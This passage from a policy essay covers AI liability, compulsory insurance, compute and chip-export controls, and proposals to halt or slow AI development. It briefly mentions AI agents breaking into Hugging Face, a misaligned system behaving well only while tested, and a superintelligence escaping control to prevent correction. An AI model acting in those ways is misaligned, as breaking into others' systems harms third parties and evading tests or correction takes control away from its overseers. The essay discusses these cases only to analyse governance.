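- **Can the company pay for the harm?** If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and a regulator may have to require precautions directly. A large enough AI catastrophe would bankrupt any developer.
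- **Might it escape a lawsuit?** Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, or whose system it was. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If companies keep such incidents quiet, some of the people affected will never sue.
- **What does the system cost to run?** Courts have to act only when someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator also spends money inspecting companies that never hurt anyone. This favours liability, although a trial over an AI catastrophe could be extremely expensive.

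Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Advanced AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the developer's knowledge favours liability but its inability to pay favours regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both is generally best, since regulators know too little and companies pay for too little of the harm they do.

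Few people in the AI debate entirely reject either liability or regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments adopt proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing mainly that liability directly addresses the externality from AI development. Whether it can do so for the worst risks depends on what happens when a company can't pay damages.

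### Harm that no company could pay for

Suppose a company releases a model, creating a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company can pay at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment is only $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Even that figure is too high for a company with a market value of $1 trillion, which would be worth much less the day after it caused a disaster.

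Shavell has modelled how this affects care. Let *x* be the cost of the company's precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given those precautions, and *H* the harm. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

A company that will pay in full minimises this sum. If it has assets of only *A*, less than *H*, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead. It adds precautions until another dollar spent on them would reduce its expected liability by only one dollar. That dollar would reduce the expected harm to society by *H*/*A* dollars, or ten in the illustration.

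The company will therefore turn down some precautions that would benefit society more than they cost. Suppose it could halve the chance of the catastrophe by spending $300 million. This would save society $500 million in expected harm but save the company only $50 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would not spend the money. Strict liability doesn't help here, since the company already expects to lose everything if the catastrophe happens.

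### Weil's answer: charge for the risk in smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore have courts act when an AI system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour.

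The illustration can show how large the punitive damages would have to be. The company's expected bill falls $900 million short of the expected harm. Let *q* be the chance that the same conduct causes a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. To make up the shortfall, the punitive damages have to be

$900 million / *q*.

If *q* is 1 in 100, the punitive damages come to $90 billion. If it is 1 in 1,000, they come to $900 billion, nearly everything the company has. Below about 1 in 1,100, the company couldn't pay the punitive damages either, and the original problem returns. Weil's proposal works in full only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes, at least about nine times as common in this example.

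### Whether a smaller accident would come first

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind. The damage was limited, but the same failure of containment could be disastrous with a much more capable system. If Hugging Face sued and a court followed Weil's approach, OpenAI would pay for both the damage and the larger risk it had taken.

Other failures might come without such warning. A misaligned system that recognised tests and behaved well during them might cause no harm until people could no longer stop it, so courts would have no smaller case to hear first. Weil's proposal therefore seems better suited to failures that worsen gradually as models improve than to a sudden loss of control.

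Weil acknowledges that liability could also give developers strong incentives to prevent small accidents, or "warning shots," while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to further reduce the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Better containment would pass this test in the Hugging Face case. A filter that stopped a chatbot from giving bad medical advice probably wouldn't, because it would do little to prevent anyone from losing control of the model.

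This limit is sensible, but it requires a court to decide which precaution was most cost-effective and what else it would have prevented. Strict liability was attractive partly because courts would not have to second-guess the developer's precautions.

### Whether courts could estimate the larger risk

Ordinary liability has another advantage that Weil's punitive damages lack. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that a government has to estimate the expected harm to tax a dangerous activity, whereas under liability it only has to make injurers pay for harm that occurs. A court would have to make much the same estimate to set punitive damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

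The amount depends heavily on that estimate. If the developer's experts persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the $90 billion in the example would fall to $900 million. Serious researchers disagree about the risk from misalignment by at least a factor of 100, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show who is right. A rough charge could still be better than none, since leaving the risk out of the damages prices it at zero.

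The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Under that guideline, a smaller accident would still have to do about $10 billion of harm to support punitive damages of $90 billion. Unless the courts treated a charge for risk differently from a punishment, the charge under Weil's reform would usually be far too low.

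Human extinction would leave nobody to sue or pay damages. Weil's approach deals with this as well as any form of liability can, because it collects the money beforehand through punitive damages for smaller accidents. But the sums soon exceed what a company has. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion. If a smaller accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the punitive damages for it would have to be about $8 trillion to cover that cost. A company with $1 trillion could pay only an eighth of that, although the prospect of losing everything over a smaller accident would still give it a much stronger reason to be careful than it has now.

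### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. This increases the money available to compensate victims and makes developers pay for risk before release instead of after an accident. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for careless practices, and refuse to cover a model it considers too dangerous. Where insurance is mandatory, a refusal has the same effect as denying a licence.

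Weil would require more insurance coverage for models with greater potentially dangerous capabilities. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil, lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages for risks that insurers can't cover.

Insurance would close only part of the gap in the earlier illustration. If the developer bought $500 billion of cover on top of its own $1 trillion, victims could recover up to $1.5 trillion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a fair price for that cover would be $50 million, so the developer would bear $150 million of the $1 billion expected cost, or 15% instead of 10%.

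Insurers would also struggle to price liability insurance for AI. They can price fire insurance because they have records of many past fires and one fire rarely destroys houses all over the country. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers might respond by charging very high prices or excluding the worst cases. If they couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones and charged them all the same, insurance could even weaken the incentive to take care.

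A legislature therefore has to choose between requiring as much insurance as insurers are willing to sell, which would help with moderately large accidents but pay for only a small part of a catastrophe, and requiring enough to pay for a catastrophe, which no developer will be able to buy. The second requirement would in effect be a moratorium. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build might welcome that, but it would be more honest to vote on a moratorium openly.

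### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their claims, but later withdrew it. This summer's incidents have revived the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave the public and European businesses without full protection when a large AI company's experiment goes wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act's fines go to public budgets, so a business that an agent had broken into would still have to seek compensation under national law.

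In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Its two main shortcomings, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, are that victims generally have to prove negligence and that courts have little freedom to award punitive damages. Weil is highly confident in this description of the law but concedes that his remedies are much more controversial. He says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think the remedies are politically impossible.

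Several proposals would make it easier to sue. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover cases where an autonomous system does harm that no person chose. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be a clear example. The rule may be less useful against misuse, because a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital intends the attack. Congress would have to clarify whose intentions count.

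In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would instead extend the law on defective products. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, it would classify AI systems as products and let people bring a federal claim when one causes harm. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the Act, a company that deploys a system may be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would give deployers such as hospitals and banks a reason to avoid badly made AI, but most of them have far less money than the developer, so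 it would add little compensation after a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, exempts deployers, along with universities and ordinary users, and voids contracts that would make them cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute would also hold a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model. The only sure way to avoid this liability is not to publish the weights, and supporters of open models will object to that.

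Other bills would protect developers from lawsuits in return for openness. VentureBeat describes the RISE Act, a US Senate bill that covers AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have to publish information about their training data, tests and known failures, and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. They would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. The professionals would remain liable to their clients.

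This exchange is reasonable when a professional can check the AI system's work and pay for mistakes, but it is much harder to defend for catastrophes. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. A developer would be exempt from these conditions if it did not reasonably foresee that the model differed materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer that caused a disaster through carelessness, but not recklessness, could therefore owe the victims nothing because it had followed its own protocol.

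## Control over computing power

A government can control computing power to intervene before a frontier model exists, because training one requires thousands of specialised chips. Courts, by contrast, act after someone has suffered harm, and regulators usually judge a model that already exists.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Chips are easier to track than trained models, which are files that people can copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and doubts that a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. By contrast, a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running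 the finished model takes only a few, so controls on compute are far more useful before training than after.

Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of a site in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling units on the roofs, and worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. Coloured "ghosts" on the fans in the images showed that the fans were turning. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips filled the buildings.

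They concluded that the site's working chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Outsiders can therefore find a site this big and estimate its number of chips to within roughly a factor of two. They would probably miss a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

### Training thresholds

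A training threshold is a legal line based on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

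6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can step in without waiting to test the model.

However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, the same ability would require 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, and the requirement would fall below the threshold after about 14 months. Barnett cites estimates of the real rate that range from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the requirement would fall below the threshold in less than four months.

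A regulator can lower the compute threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recommend that a panel of experts revise it regularly. They note that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. The panel would use broad tests of ability to guide its decisions. If a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, for example, the panel could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level. But it would learn about the more efficient method only after somebody had used it.

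Training compute is also an incomplete guide to a model's ability, because developers can improve a "reasoning" model's answers without more training by running it for longer on each problem. A training-compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which developers to inspect, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls applied to shipping chips but largely not to renting them, so Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a report in the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100 chips in 2026. That is about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

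A new American rule, in force since 19 November, extends the controls to rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these would take about six months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

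The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites. Overseas data centres that serve companies in the embargoed countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Al Ramiah and colleagues want such checks on buyers of compute everywhere, like those banks make on their customers. The United States is not moving towards a worldwide system, and the November rule formally scraps most of a 2025 plan to license chip sales across the world.

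### What export controls have achieved

The controls have probably kept China well behind in compute. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Of the other big Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia.

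One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to a chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Smuggling is unlikely to remove this bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it obtained domestically in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much compute as Nvidia.

Chinese companies have built capable models despite a shortage of chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek will use them to run finished models for users and has no current plans to train on them. But developers are starting to use Huawei's chips for training as well. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei used them for the later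 stages of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Huawei has also pretrained a 505-billion-parameter model without any Nvidia chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

Seven percent of Colossus 2 is still a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's top speed as 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, with every chip on a single job, the site could train the 400-billion-parameter model from the example in about a week.

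In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months, according to a report in The Information cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They thought it could widen to nine months if American companies completely stopped them from training on the outputs of American models. Rented and smuggled chips helped keep the gap small. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, accessed most of its Nvidia chips through data centres abroad and has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia. The new rule may therefore slow Chinese developers considerably, but it is too recent to judge.

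Supporters of the controls warn that loosening them would quickly undo their effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 at the earliest. However, the Chinese government is pressing companies to buy domestic chips, and American restrictions strengthen its case. If China develops its own complete supply chain, a later global agreement would require monitoring more factories, some of them in a country with little reason to trust the United States.

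### Locating chips and building limits into them

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling them, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that a federal indictment accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips.

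The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements by the company, and "pings", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy.

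The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) disclaims legal expertise but points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare for them, and the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

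The bill may become law soon. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that supporters want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released a text that would further restrict China's access to AI chips, and Shepardson and Freifeld expected a vote within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

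A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore build limits into the hardware itself:

- **Operation caps** would stop a training run once it reached a set number of operations.
- **Offline licensing** would make a chip stop working after a certain amount of use unless its owner installed a new licence.
- **Fixed sets** would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others, so nobody could join thousands into one large cluster.
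- **Model locking** would restrict which models a chip could run.

They acknowledge that the hardware changes need more research. Chips already in use would also lack these features, so for years the limits would cover only part of the world's compute.

### A reporting line or a pause button

The EU uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations to decide which developers must test their models and report incidents. A treaty could ban training above the same threshold. Both rules would require the same calculation of computing power and much of the same equipment to check it.

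Al Ramiah and colleagues propose stricter control through a global "Compute Pause Button", which is a system of rules and checks, not an actual switch. Governments would agree on a ceiling for training runs, register chips from the factory to the user, and limit how many chips companies could make or sell. Licences and operation caps would block most violations in advance, and auditors would look for the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where a code sets the rates, employers withhold the money before paying workers, and auditors later search for evasion. The proposal doesn't assume that governments are willing to do any of this yet.

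Barnett describes a similar regime, in which governments would move every large cluster into monitored data centres and restrict research on more efficient training. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same controls to slow AI development or steer it towards safer methods as it would to halt it. This is true if the government insists on high assurance that developers are complying, but a government that relies on liability or companies' own reports needs far fewer controls.

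American export controls have a different aim, continued American leadership in technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists among its objectives in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). People who support a register of chips may want opposite things from it, since it could help the United States stay ahead of China or help both countries verify that neither was training a forbidden model.

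### Smuggling and distributed training

A country that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling, because it needs much more compute than its rival and a few thousand smuggled chips barely change the ratio. A halt is more fragile, because one secret training run could defeat it. Around 6,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the example within three months. A model trained that way today is unlikely to be catastrophic, but better methods would let the same chips produce steadily more capable models.

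Developers could also split a training run across many small clusters connected by the internet. Fifty clusters of 760 H100s could finish the example run in two weeks if the connections caused no delay. In practice they would, though researchers are finding ways to reduce it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But skilled operators might disguise the traffic, and smaller permitted clusters would mean many more places to inspect.

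Governments may be the hardest to check. A state that expected a ban could stockpile chips, or refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might manage a few uncooperative states, but not if they held enough chips.

### Power in the hands of the state

A government that decides who may use large amounts of compute has power over the companies, universities and political opponents that need it. If the government stopped private AI training but exempted its own military, it would also end up with the most capable AI in the country. Inspections by other states would reduce this danger, but a military is more likely to refuse these inspections than any others.

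Officials may also use their discretion for reasons unrelated to safety. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that when the Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments say they had been pursuing the case since 2024. Still, a system meant to prevent a catastrophe would be weaker if a president could relax it during trade talks.

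Good monitoring equipment could limit the intrusion. Ideally, it would show only whether chips were training a large model. Barnett expects that states that didn't trust the equipment might demand to see every job, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off.

A high threshold also exempts most people, at least at first. But if training efficiency triples every year, a rule that begins by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips has to cover clusters of about 40 five years later to detect the training of equally capable systems. Governments could slow this fall in the threshold by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett suggests enforcing such restrictions by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

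## Halting or slowing development

Controls on computing power could enforce either a halt or a slowdown. A halt keeps AI below a fixed level of capability until people know how to make more capable systems safe. A slowdown lets AI keep improving, but more slowly, in the hope that safety research catches up. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories continued. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, and more detailed plans have followed.

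### Why no building code would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. A superintelligent system that escaped control could prevent people from fixing it, so they might not get another try after the first serious failure.

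Licences and safety standards don't solve this, because nobody knows what a standard should require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that regulators know no more than companies about how to align such a system. Developers don't write a model's goals, and they can't set them by adjusting its hundreds of billions of parameters by hand. Companies still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, which should be a much easier problem.

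Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to halt development, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

The argument depends on alignment remaining unsolved, and Scher and colleagues offer intuitions for that rather than a full defence. Some researchers hope that AI will solve alignment itself, but they reply that early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to do this work. AI's mathematical results in 2026 weaken the doubt about ability. The doubt about trust remains, because nobody can check a system's goals the way a computer checks a proof.

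### Four versions of a halt

The Future of Life Institute published the simplest version, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how they would know that a laboratory was about to break it. That vagueness probably helped it attract over 65,000 signatures by the end of the month (Future of Life Institute, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*). One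 signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, would go much further. In a 2026 interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he proposed getting rid of giant AI data centres, all recent AI chips and the means of making advanced chips. People would keep their ordinary computers. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, would enforce this until people had answered the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction".

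Yudkowsky and Soares would keep the chips but have an international authority monitor any group of more than eight of 2024's best chips. They would outlaw research into more powerful AI and, as a last resort, have states destroy a data centre run in violation of the treaty. They set no date for lifting the ban.

Scher and colleagues turn this approach into a draft treaty:

- **Large training runs.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much.
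- **Medium runs.** Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Existing models.** People could go on using them, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, governments would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings.
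- **Research.** Governments would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

The restrictions would last until, for example, alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on which methods work. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would run the governing council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would manage inspections and could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

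### Could anyone verify it?

Someone secretly using 16 H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The chip monitoring described earlier should catch anyone using thousands. More efficient training methods are harder to guard against. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though they say they dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview and watch. That might expose a large secret project, but it could easily miss a group of three people developing a better method.

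Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their main precedent. It has kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea signed and then left. A treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one country built the technology.

The draft is also dated because it assumes that governments will act before AI can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that if governments act later, they will need more invasive controls, covering how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls.

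### Would China take part?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. A halt therefore has to be global. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else through security guarantees, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions.

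Rendall and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement to freeze AI development. A freeze would also end the American lead, to China's benefit. But they argue that a race has at most one winner, who may not be American, and that a country afraid of being overtaken may be quicker to strike in a crisis. Both sides therefore have reasons to negotiate, but an American president who expects to win the race will find them harder to accept than a Chinese leader who expects to lose.

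Another difficulty is that both countries would have equal power, so the council could act only when its members agreed. The head of the technical body could lower the training limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. After that, either government could block the lower limit, even if better methods had made the old limit unsafe.

### The power to enforce it

Mattila objects that a halt would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and wants its supporters to prove their case first. Krueger shares part of this worry. He expects any new AI system to have an openly available version within about a year. After that, a government could control its use only by watching everyone's computers, an approach he calls "lock it down" and considers dangerous and likely to fail. Removing the specialised hardware would make such surveillance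 unnecessary. This is a good argument for acting early, but confiscating the world's AI chips would itself take considerable force.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because between one and ten people might come to control a superintelligent system. This danger arises only if someone can control such a system, which they doubt, so the reply is most useful against people who think alignment is easy. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues would give the authorities narrow powers, share those powers among countries and make the work transparent.

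Enforcement against countries outside the treaty would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to disrupting their AI projects. Disrupting a nuclear-armed country's projects could start the kind of war the treaty was partly meant to prevent.

### Lives lost to delay

A halt would also postpone any benefits superintelligence might bring to medicine and prosperity. Around 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, but building it now carries a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss from building it now is 800 million lives, while each year of delay means 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. A halt that removed the danger completely would be worthwhile for up to about 27 years. At a 1% chance of extinction, that limit falls to less than three years.

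Existing models and specialised medical tools would remain available during a halt, so people would lose less by waiting. Taking future generations into account would also favour a much longer halt. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today and thinks the risk is small has good reason to oppose a halt lasting decades.

### How much time safety research needs

A slowdown sacrifices less than a halt, but it helps only if people use the time well. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a regulator limit capability growth, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested more specific rules. Governments could pause work on stronger models and use the chips to serve customers. They could reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. They could require laboratories to do AI research with models nine months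 out of date. Or they could cap the existential risk each company may create at a level such as 1% a month, although five companies that each stayed at that cap for a year would together create a risk of about 45%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models when a slowdown can succeed. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, a period that lasts 18 months if development isn't slowed. A laboratory divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will never exceed about 1% and, to keep a rival from taking the lead, that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late.

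Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

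If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises. To keep them all, productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed figure. The minimum is higher in practice because the laboratory needs some compute for development, and a closer rival also raises it. If the regulator can allow only six months of delay, the minimum rises to 72%.

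Gan finds that a laboratory can come close to the best possible result by doing safety research first and developing new capabilities afterwards. Waiting sacrifices less than it appears to because compute keeps growing. After a year, compute has quadrupled, so the laboratory can use an eighth of it for capability research that would have taken half at the start, and put the rest into safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both its goals, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two.

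These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model also represents the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the rival can't slow down or speed up in response. The exact numbers probably matter less than the result that a slowdown without added safety research gives existing AI models more time to cause a catastrophe, since they remain dangerous for as long as people run them.

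The model also helps explain why some people want a halt rather than a slowdown. Even Gan's successful plan leaves an 8% risk, close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. A 12-month delay would also be too short if alignment takes decades.

### Adopting AI gradually

Gan's model concerns how fast laboratories should build AI, while a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which Gan cites, concerns how fast the rest of the economy should adopt a new technology. In their model, the new technology raises productivity faster than the old one but may prove harmful, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the danger over time.

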